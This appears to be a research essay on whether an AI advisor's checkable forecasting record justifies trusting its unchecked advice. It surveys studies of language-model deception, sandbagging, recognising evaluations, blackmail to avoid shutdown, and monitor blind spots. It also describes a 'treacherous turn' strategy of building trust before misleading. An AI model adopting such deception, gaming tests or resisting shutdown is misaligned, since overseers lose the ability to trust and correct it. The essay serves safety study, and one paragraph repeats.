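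Eight models took turns as the informed player, and they behaved deceptively in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6%, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so every time. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent, which is what Grok mostly did. The two Claude models usually went further and suggested the deadly room to another player. All players were told to maximise their score, and the informed player was also told that its knowledge was secret, so some models may have seen deception as part of the game.

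Two models appeared in both studies. GLM-5.2 never lied to customers when it had only a business incentive, but was deceptive in 78% of its *Four Bridges* games. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were about 2% and 59%. The broader definition probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, the customer-service results alone would have been a poor guide to how either model would behave in the game. The finance minister has a similar problem if her system's record contains only monthly figures.

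In another version of *Four Bridges*, all the players knew that one of them had the secret, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other players pressed the informed one to identify itself. But players made false statements about their knowledge or a room's safety in 42 of these games, compared with one game in the original version. In most of the 42, a player denied knowing the secret.

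Honest warnings were also more useful when everyone knew that one player was informed. In the original version, players often doubted them, and those who voiced doubts entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not. Even when the informed player was honest, someone entered the deadly room in 88% of games in that version, compared with 0.4% when everyone had this knowledge. A decision maker who asks directly what an advisor knows may therefore get more honest answers and have better grounds for believing them, though some advisors will still lie.

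### Whether higher stakes lead to more lying

The deceptive tactic requires an advisor to behave differently when a question matters more. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, now well out of date. They took situations from several existing sets of tests, had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with how deceptively Llama had behaved.

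Deception rose with the stakes in one set of prompts about lying and in tests of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. It showed no clear relationship with the stakes in role-playing scenarios or in tests that pressed the model to contradict what it believed. Deception fell as the stakes rose in a test about disclosing possible rule violations to an auditor, where the model seemed more willing to report serious violations than minor ones.

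McKenzie and colleagues describe these results as "still very unclear". GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings to prompts that put more pressure on the model to lie, so the ratings may partly measure pressure. The tests also differed in many other ways. A model might report a serious violation because it cares about the harm, or because it expects the auditor to discover it anyway.

In a cleaner test, Casey and colleagues changed one sentence of *Four Bridges* to tell the informed player that the deadly room was permanently fatal. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, and every other model stayed within ten percentage points of its original rate. However, the models were playing a game and may not have thought that anyone would really be harmed.

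These two studies measured the stakes for other people, but a strategic advisor would care about its own. *The Confidence Game* is the only one of these experiments that varied the advisor's own stakes directly. When the weight on the first fee rose from 5% to 65%, the model's rate of false confidence rose by about 15 percentage points. Most of that increase came between 45% and 65%, where the theory predicts a jump for an advisor with a fragile reputation. This is some evidence that a model can adjust its honesty to its own stakes when researchers spell out the payoffs.

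None of these experiments reproduces the minister's situation, in which the advisor gives a long series of honest forecasts before one important question that it could answer misleadingly. Researchers could adapt Ettinger and Jehiel's game quite easily by making a model the advisor, rewarding it for the decision maker's losses and checking whether it lied only on the fifth question.

That would show whether a model can discover the deceptive tactic when given a reason to, but not whether any model has aims that would lead it to use the tactic on its own. To test that, researchers would need a model that already had such an aim, perhaps because they had trained it to have one. They would also need to ask the important question in a way the model did not recognise as a test.

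### Behaving well for the grader

The last requirement is hard to meet because a model may behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Casey and colleagues suggest that this may encourage deception when deception scores higher, and cite *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026).

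A model that has learned to get high grades has an incentive to answer well when the context suggests it will be graded. The minister's monthly forecasts would look the same whether the system aimed to help her or to score well. Unlike a patient strategic advisor, though, a model that aims only for a high score on the current question has no plan for the currency decision. Its advice there might be careless or flattering without being part of a hidden plan.

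Models may also behave better in tests of honesty because they recognise that they are being tested. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models in 1,052 scenarios that tempted them to deceive people, cheat on tests or evade control. The rate of bad behaviour ranged from 14% to 73% across models. Newer models did far better than older ones from the same developer. For example, GLM-4.7 behaved badly in 71% of scenarios and its successor, GLM-5, in 14%.

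Kumarage and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. They note that models behaved best in scenarios designed to see whether they would react to signs of evaluation. The average rate of bad behaviour was 29% in those scenarios, compared with 57% in scenarios based on strategic games. This gap would be expected if models behaved well because they detected a test, but the strategic games may simply have given them stronger incentives to misbehave.

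## Whether good work that can be checked is evidence about advice that cannot

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test resembles an AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. That AI's aims conflict with its builders' aims. It cooperates while it is weak, because they could still correct it or shut it down, and pursues its own aims once they no longer can. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". The finance ministry's system could follow the same strategy without being powerful, since it would need only the minister's trust and one decision that affected its aims.

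### What the strategy requires of an AI system

The least certain requirement is that the model has an aim that lasts beyond the questions people can check. A model that only seeks a good grade for its current answer would have no such aim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models were pursuing a goal that the test's instructions had given them, and their behaviour also depended on details that should not affect a settled aim. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly continuing a dramatic story of the kind it had seen in science fiction. A model whose conduct changes with its name probably can't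 keep to a plan for four years. But Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and later models may have steadier aims.

The system would also have to recognise the question that matters. A minister's question about abandoning the currency is obviously important, but the system must also judge whether she is really asking or only testing it. Models can already spot some tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on studying the inner workings of models, the speaker recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour because it had realised they were tests. A strategic advisor would reveal its aims if it mistook a test for the real decision, but would only miss an opportunity if it made the opposite mistake. If it expected many more opportunities, it would probably be truthful whenever it was in doubt, which gives the minister some protection.

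Many copies of the system may run at once, and all must keep to the strategy. They could do so without communicating, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. But if each of 10,000 copies had a one in 10,000 chance of acting on the aim too early, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The ministry might still not notice, because a wrong answer can be either deception or a mistake, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out.

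The developer would probably also replace the model several times over four years, and the new versions might not share its aims. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they should follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A strategic advisor might therefore spend years building trust that its successor used for different aims, which makes the long strategy less attractive.

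This does not protect the minister much, because she trusts the system by name and credits each new version with the whole record. If the latest version were the first to have an aim of its own, it could mislead her about the currency after its predecessors had earned her trust honestly.

A strategic advisor must also expect trust to bring influence. The model in *The Confidence Game* misjudged how much the decision maker trusted it, even though the researchers had told it how much. Future models may be better at predicting this influence, because AI researchers openly discuss handing decisions to systems that do well in tests, and models can learn from those discussions.

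Finally, the strategy works only if developers don't notice the reasoning behind it. Current models do much of their reasoning in text that developers can monitor, but the monitors are imperfect. Anthropic has built a benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, from transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems. A system might also have no such reasoning to write down if its training had left it with a habit of answering important questions differently.

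### Extending trust in small steps

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people could hand over work to AI systems even when they can't check all of it. He focused mainly on AI companies handing over their own safety research. He considered having a company ask an AI advisor whether to trust that advisor.

Clymer thinks a model's ability is fairly easy to test. For example, developers could remove a year of published research from its training data and see whether the model can rediscover the results. He thinks trust is harder to establish. He argues that a model that behaves well in tests will probably behave well on a similar task, unless it has been hiding its aims. He therefore recommends that developers avoid large jumps between the tasks they have tested and the tasks they hand over.

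Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its best-known pessimists, replied by asking how judges who cannot tell good advice from bad could ever get an advisor they are justified in trusting. His example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. If it had tried to train an AI to say whether that forecast rested on social conformity, using only its own material and judges who always preferred reassuring essays, the AI would have learned to write reassuring essays. Training can produce good answers when the judges recognise them, but otherwise it tends to produce answers that exploit the judges' mistakes.

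This objection applies even if the AI has no hidden aim. If economists had rated the ministry system's policy advice during training, it would have learned to give advice that economists find convincing. Its correct inflation forecasts would not show whether that advice was also right.

Clymer answered with an example of how trust could grow in small steps. He imagined an AI that faithfully simulates three months of Yudkowsky's work. That simulation builds and checks another that can work for six months, which builds one that can work for a year, and so on.

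This objection applies even if the AI has no hidden aim. If economists had rated the ministry system's policy advice during training, the system would have learned to give advice that economists find convincing. Its correct inflation forecasts would not show whether that advice was also right.

Another participant returned to Yudkowsky's question of why an AI trained on tasks that people can check should be trustworthy on tasks they can't. Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current opinions would fail, and proposed training it to imitate how people improve their opinions. Developers would check whether it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and then let it work for a long time. This seems a better target, because people can see how a model revises its answers on questions they understand. But the proposal still assumes that good habits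 of reasoning will carry over to questions they don't understand.

Small steps may also fail to expose a strategic advisor, which could behave well through every doubling because it is waiting for an opportunity rather than a longer task. Clymer gives the example of a simulation that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when it has to build its successor. He thinks developers might be able to detect such a thought, and that detecting or preventing it is the main problem human researchers need to solve. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a successful simulation of him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer said he would not be surprised if it became dangerous by default, but thought researchers could study how to avoid this.

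### What to do after detecting a plan to deceive

Oliver Habryka, another participant, asked what developers would do after finding such a thought. If they trained the model not to have it, they would probably just make the model better at hiding it, and then struggle to tell whether they had solved the problem or only removed the evidence. He thought the natural response was to stop.

Others suggested keeping the detector out of training. When it finds a plan to deceive, developers could discard the model and train a new one by a different method. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a hypothetical example in which only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. In this example, aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time.

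If developers penalise models during training for failing the test, a misaligned model can learn to pass with only a small change. A model that passes is then probably no more likely to be aligned than before, so the chance stays at about 10%. If developers run the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

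The gain from testing depends on having a good test and enough methods that work. If only 1% of methods worked and aligned models were just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, MacDermott calculates that a model that passed would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five such tests would raise that chance to about 24% if their errors were independent.

The example also assumes that each training method succeeds or fails independently. One commenter objected that alignment may be easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep training new models until one passes will eventually get a passing model, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. The test is still useful if they count the failures. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned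 if it was the first one tested, 10% if one model failed before it, and about 1% if two did.

Even so, selecting models with a test seems safer than training them to pass it. Not everyone distinguishes sharply between the two. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some signals of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back, and that the signals developers hold back determine how well they can measure alignment later. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect signals can produce good behaviour, and suggests that current models' behaviour may be an encouraging sign.

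If the developers trained the system to forecast, its accuracy in the ministry's track record mainly shows that this training worked. Otherwise, it is stronger evidence of how the system approaches a task it hasn't practised.

### What tests can establish once scheming is ruled out

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He considers a case where people let AI systems make nearly all the strategic decisions about AI risk because checking every decision has become too slow. He expects behavioural tests to give developers a decent amount of useful information, but not high assurance. The tests are unlikely to withstand an AI that is trying to manipulate them. Developers would therefore need another way to rule out scheming, which is what a strategic advisor with long-term aims would be doing.

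Greenblatt's tests are meant to show whether an AI that isn't scheming will apply its abilities properly to work that nobody can check. One test would use a field that people already understand, such as string theory. Developers would withhold the later results from the AI's training data, let it work from an early stage of the field, and compare its progress with what people found. Another would use unpublished research, which the AI can't have seen.

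Forecasting is one of his more speculative suggestions. Suppose developers have never trained an AI to make forecasts, then give it huge resources and ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce. A well-motivated AI might train a copy of itself to forecast, test how that copy handles information it wasn't trained on, and combine several methods. The forecasts are easy to score, but producing them requires judgement and effort that also matter for tasks nobody can score. If the developers had trained the AI on forecasting directly, it might have learned a technique useful only for forecasting.

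This makes a forecasting record less informative when developers have worked hardest to improve it. Greenblatt also wants AI advisors to be well calibrated and exceptionally good at forecasting, and the easiest way to achieve that would be to train them on forecasting. He suggests training on some kinds of task and testing on very different ones, then swapping the two sets to see what carries over. The ministry would need to know which questions the developers used for training, as well as how many the system answered correctly.

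Greenblatt is less worried than Clymer about the length of the task. He suggests a trial lasting a fifth as long as the real work, so developers would have to extrapolate by only a factor of five. If an AI working 50 times as fast as a person were to run a project for five months, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work.

The harder problem is checking the result. If a project depends on difficult conceptual reasoning, people may need many months or years to judge whether several years' worth of it is any good. Some parts of the real work, such as building a more capable AI or lobbying a government, would also be too risky to include in a trial. *Returning to ARC* says that even researchers optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to fail eventually, when people relying on untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

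Greenblatt proposes deliberately weakening the checks on an AI to estimate how much its good behaviour depends on them. Developers could train several versions of the AI, with human judges checking some more thoroughly than others, and then assess all the versions with the best methods available. If performance fell sharply as the training checks got worse, it would probably also fall on real tasks that are too hard for even the best judges. If performance hardly changed, developers would have some reason to trust the AI beyond what they could check. The ministry could ask its supplier for such a comparison, and would learn more from it about unchecked advice than from another year of monthly forecasts.

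### Good behaviour that does not carry over

A system with a good record can also give bad advice because its training never taught it how to behave in the new situation. Kutasov and colleagues think this was the main reason the Claude 4 models misbehaved. Nearly all the training meant to make those models behave well used ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail scenarios they acted on their own with software tools.

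The researchers tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on scenarios similar to the tests. In each, the AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training on about 10,000 examples of refusing the unethical option reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

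But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its test results therefore made its behaviour elsewhere look better than it was, and the difference can be explained without a hidden plan.

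The researchers got better results by writing training conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI never had to act in these conversations, yet they reduced misbehaviour on the tests about as much as the larger set of explained refusals, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

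Other experiments have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portray AI as either well behaved or badly behaved. The two kinds of document produced similar results in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. Even in tests close to the documents, the harmful effects of portraying AI as badly behaved tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and documents differed, but they show that developers can't assume good behaviour will carry over.

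A model can more easily look better than it is when its work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems' write-ups sometimes convince AI reviewers that the systems have achieved something when they haven't. Reviewers' ratings can be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because the runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less. Systems that choose their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to milder criticism. The author tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems. A system with that habit could give the minister an overconfident case for the currency union even if it didn't care whether the country joined.

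### Telling the two explanations apart

The ministry would have to vary the question and see what changed the advice, because one wrong recommendation would not be enough to show which explanation was correct. The table gives the expected results if the system is capable and only one explanation applies.

| What the ministry varies | Strategic advisor | Good behaviour that does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
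| An unfamiliar question with little at stake | Good advice | Often poor advice |
| A familiar kind of question with much at stake | May mislead | Usually good advice |
| Which option serves the suspected aim | Advice follows the aim | No consistent change |
| The opinion of the official who asks | Little change | May move towards that opinion |

The third row is probably the most useful. Suppose the ministry suspects that the system favours whatever benefits its developer. It could write several versions of a decision, changing which option benefits the developer while keeping the economics the same. If the system simply lacked skill, its recommendations would not be expected to follow the developer's benefit. But the ministry has to guess the system's aim correctly, and a strategic system might recognise that it is being tested.

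The fourth row helps to distinguish a hidden aim from flattery, which can also push advice consistently in one direction. A minister who favours the union and an adviser of hers who opposes it could put the same question to the system. If it recommended joining to the minister and staying out to the adviser, flattery would be the more likely explanation. This test is weaker against a system that flatters people on small matters to gain influence over larger ones.

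Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures in Anthropic's audits fit good behaviour not carrying over between situations better than they fit a long-term strategy. An advisor that was protecting its reputation and could recognise the audits would have behaved well in them. The model's perfect score in the tests it did recognise is harder to interpret. It may have been hiding something, or may have learned to behave well in situations that look like tests without any further aim.

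Further training would also affect the two kinds of system differently. If good behaviour carries over poorly from training, teaching the system the reasons for that behaviour should improve its conduct in situations the developers never trained on, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues. But the results could be misleading, because a strategic advisor would also appear to improve in any audit it recognised. *When is misalignment just a bug* treats much misbehaviour as similar to software faults, but expresses much less confidence that the same approach would help with strategic deception.

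Developers therefore need audits that the system mistakes for real decisions. Greenblatt suggests misleading the AI about some aspect of the tests and seeing whether its behaviour changes, even if this means building an entire fake world. For the ministry's system, that might require false news reports, invented economic data and officials who appear to be preparing for the union. If the advice changed only when the system believed the decision was real, poor carry-over would be a much less likely explanation. But an honest system might also become more cautious when it thought the consequences were real, so the developers would need to check whether the change served some aim or just reflected greater care.

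## Choosing the questions that make up the record

Any ministry can choose which questions it asks an advisor, though few could build a fake world to test one. The finance minister's system earned its reputation mostly on monthly figures, and a long run of correct answers to easy questions can hide a serious failure on a hard one.

### How easy questions hide a failure

Suppose the system makes 100 forecasts. In 99 of them, the event has a true chance of 95%, and the system knows this and reports it. Its expected Brier score on each is

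0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

Even a forecaster who knew the exact chances couldn't improve on that, because one event in twenty will still fail to happen. On the remaining question, the true chance is 90% but the system's forecast is 10%. Its expected score there is 0.73, compared with 0.09 for an honest answer. This raises its expected average over all 100 questions only from about 0.048 to 0.054.

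A system that said 87% instead of 95% on every easy question would also average about 0.054, so the minister could not tell from the average whether her system was slightly too cautious everywhere or grossly wrong once. She would probably not notice a problem, because luck typically moves an average over 100 such questions by about 0.02, three times as much as the bad answer does. If the system gave one such answer in every hundred, she would need nearly 4,000 forecasts before the effect was twice the size of the luck.

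A harsher scoring rule doesn't solve this. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends logarithmic scoring when the main worry is missing a catastrophe. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens, so the penalty is large when f is tiny. But in the example above, the bad answer raises the average logarithmic score by only 9%, compared with 13% for the Brier score.

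### Separate scores and fair comparisons

The ministry would do better to score hard questions separately. A set of 500 forecasts with the same mix would include five hard questions, and the system would have given each event a 10% chance. There is a 92% chance that at least four of the five would happen. If the true chance of each were 10%, that would occur in about one in 2,200 such records. The average over all 500 forecasts would still look normal.

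The ministry has to sort the questions before it knows the answers. It could call a question hard if past frequencies are far from 0% and 100%, or if other forecasters disagree about it. If it looked for the worst-scoring group afterwards, it would eventually find one that scored badly by chance. Scores for small groups are also noisy, so it can't divide the record very finely.

Separate scores for each subject also matter, because forecasters who are good overall can share a weak subject. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Overall scores would not have helped a decision maker choose between the two groups for advice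 on AI.

A separate score for a group of questions helps only after some of them have been resolved. If the system first lies about currency unions when the minister asks whether to join one, its score on that subject before then will be either perfect or empty.

Another remedy is to compare the system with a simple baseline, such as the past frequency of an event or a market price. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price for some questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared their forecasts with those prices. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. An entrant could therefore have had an impressive score even though its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the prices it was given.

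The ministry could also have several forecasters answer the same questions. A hard question is hard for all of them, so differences in their scores are more likely to reflect differences in skill or honesty. But several copies of one model would not be a useful comparison, since they may share mistakes and aims.

None of these comparisons is fair if the advisor can choose its questions. Suppose half of the possible questions concern events with a 95% chance and the other half concern events with a 60% chance. An advisor that knows all the chances and answers only the easy half scores 0.0475 on average. An equally able advisor that answers everything looks three times as bad, with an average score of about 0.144. Garbo could also choose what he reported to the Germans.

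The minister's staff should therefore write the questions and require an answer to each. If the system declines to answer one, they can score it as if it had given the baseline forecast. The wording also has to be exact. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without needing it clarified. Even a precise question can become impossible to score. Open Philanthropy, which has examined old long-range forecasts, notes that a government agency may stop reliably measuring the quantity before the forecast can be checked.

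### Tests that ignorant forecasters can pass

A good record is normally at least evidence of ability, but some tests can be passed without any. Calibration is the best-known example. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the events can make forecasts that eventually become calibrated, whatever happens. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, because an opponent who could predict them all could always arrange events to make them miscalibrated.

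Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version of the method. Each day the forecaster says that the chance of rain is either 25% or 75%. To pass this crude test, it must eventually rain on no more than half of the 25% days and on no less than half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two numbers:

d = (½ − share of 75% days with rain) × share of all days with a 75% forecast

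e = (share of 25% days with rain − ½) × share of all days with a 25% forecast.

A positive number means the corresponding forecast has a bad record so far. If d is zero or less, the forecaster gives 75%. If d is positive but e is zero or less, it gives 25%. If both are positive, it gives 25% with probability d/(d + e) and 75% otherwise.

Suppose it has forecast a 75% chance of rain on 60 days, with rain on 24 of them, and a 25% chance on 40 days, with rain on 22. Then d is 0.06 and e is 0.02, so it next forecasts 25% with probability three quarters, favouring the forecast with the smaller error so far. This requires no knowledge of the weather, and a finer set of forecasts can bring its calibration as close to perfect as one likes.

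A Brier score would expose this trick. If rain falls at random on half of all days, the forecaster scores about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. But Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that ignorant forecasters can pass a very wide class of tests.

In his setting, the forecaster knows the test and announces a complete theory in advance, which gives a probability for each event after every possible history. Suppose the test always passes or fails the theory after a finite number of events, and a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then for any δ above zero, a forecaster who knows nothing about the true probabilities can choose a theory at random in a way that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever happens. So if a test passes every true expert at least 95% of the time,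 an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew which probabilities nature had chosen, it could announce them and pass. A theorem about such games shows that a single method of choosing a theory at random does almost as well, whatever nature does.

An ignorant forecaster can pass a test that compares it with a baseline. Suppose the ministry asks ten yes-or-no questions and passes any forecaster that gives the actual sequence of answers a higher probability than the baseline did. There are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster can pick one at random, declare it impossible, and raise the baseline's probability for all the others in proportion. It then passes unless the sequence it picked occurs, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing.

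The ministry can prevent this by requiring a large margin. If a theory must give the actual answers at least 20 times the probability that the baseline gives them, no theory has more than a 5% chance of passing when the baseline is correct. But a true expert who agrees with the baseline will also fail, which violates Sandroni's conditions. The ministry can probably accept that, because it gains little from an expert who only repeats what it already knows.

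Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) avoid the problem differently in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. Their test passes true experts with certainty, and every method of choosing theories at random fails it on some sequences of events. However, the test may never reach a final verdict, so a ministry with a deadline could not rely on it. They point out that, given any finite list of possible sets of true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that is almost sure to pass if one of those sets is correct.

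Testing several forecasters against each other is more promising. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when the others made a particular forecast. Suppose one advisor always says 50%, and rain does fall on half of all days. Another says 80% on some days and 20% on the rest, and is right about both. On the days when the second advisor says 80%, it rains 80% of the time, so the first advisor's 50% is wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes this test, while ignorant ones fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

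These results concern only ability, since a strategic advisor that knows the probabilities can pass all these tests by telling the truth. Calibration alone would not even have shown the minister that the system had this ability. She needs to know how much better the system did than a baseline or a competing forecaster.

### From months to decades

A record can also mislead because its questions resolve long before the decision's results appear. The best long-range evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could fully score only in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change, including by secession.

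Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against everyone else's 0.092. A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measured the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

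| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Within a subject, then, short-range results were some guide to long-range ones. Specialists who had an advantage at five years still had it at 25, and accuracy fell faster on the subject where expertise had not helped in the short run. Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion from the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. The spread of nuclear weapons may fit that description better than secession does, and it is not obvious which of the two a currency union resembles.

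The study offers the minister only limited reassurance. It compares groups of people and does not show that the individuals who did best over five years also did best over 25. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and attribute the long-range success partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

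The same data show that a good record on a 25-year question may not help with a 100-year one. The proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, compared with 18% from the others, and were more accurate because no war occurred. But over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had been more accurate would hardly have changed the estimate. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on the 25-year question.

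AI forecasters have an excellent short-range record but no long-range record of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, written at an earlier stage of ForecastBench, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Several had probably done so by July. A system from Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than questions about data series, because they often concern one-off events.

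Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus show a similar pattern. According to Wilson, the best bots trailed professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but had almost caught up in summer 2026, when four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But the questions in these contests resolve quickly. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament were about events between January and May. Winning every such contest would not show how well a system judges the next ten years.

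The subject of a question matters for AI forecasters as it does for people. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year, and that AI went on to solve one.

### Questions that tempt a strategic advisor

To tell an honest advisor from a strategic one, the ministry needs questions that the strategic one would gain by answering falsely. Without that incentive, even a hard, long-range question in the right subject may test only ability.

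Suppose the minister suspects that her system wants the currency union for reasons of its own. While deciding whether to open negotiations, she asks it how likely the neighbour's largest bank is to need a rescue within 18 months. A high figure might stop the talks from going ahead. If the true figure is high, an honest system will report it, but a strategic one might not. If a strategic system would misreport the figure half the time, three truthful answers of this kind would raise the odds that the system is honest rather than strategic from 5 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

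A question is useful only if it matters to the system's aim now, its answer will become known before the main decision, and the true answer works against that aim. A system that aims to bring about the union gains nothing by hiding good news about it, so the minister learns little when the system reports good news correctly.

She should score the system on every question that bears on the union, not just those where the news turned out to be bad, and check whether the errors lean one way. Even the best forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, so choosing questions by their outcome would reward whoever was most pessimistic. For each event that would favour joining, the ministry subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and averages the results. An honest, well-informed system should average close to zero.

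This detects a slant much faster than a Brier score does. Suppose the favourable events each have a 70% chance and the system always says 80%. The average error is then 0.10, and after about 85 questions it would be twice the size of the error typically produced by chance. The slant adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, and detecting that increase by the same standard would take about 3,000 questions.

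A one-sided error does not prove a motive, however. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups were also too optimistic about carbon capture, and there is no reason to think they were trying to mislead anyone. The ministry should therefore compare the system's slant with that of capable forecasters who gain nothing from the union. If they share it, a shared mistake is the more likely explanation.

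The larger difficulty is that a patient advisor will resist the temptation to mislead the ministry if a later decision matters enough to it. The ministry then gets an honest answer to an important question but learns little about whether the advisor is trustworthy.

### Forecasts of what the recommended action will cause

The questions closest to the minister's decision are the two conditional forecasts, one for joining and one for staying out. She will take only one option, so one of the forecasts will never resolve.

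That can give an advisor a reason to lie even if it cares only about its score. The Brier score is normally a proper scoring rule, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines as one where a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this guarantee can fail when the forecast determines the decision.

Suppose the system estimates that the economy has a 60% chance of doing well if the country joins and a 10% chance if it stays out. The minister will choose the option with the higher forecast and score the system on the result. If the system reports both estimates truthfully, she joins, and its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it instead gives joining only a 5% chance, she stays out. Its 10% forecast for staying out was truthful, so its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The lie greatly improves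 the system's record and deprives the country of a much better option, and it is never tested because the country doesn't join.

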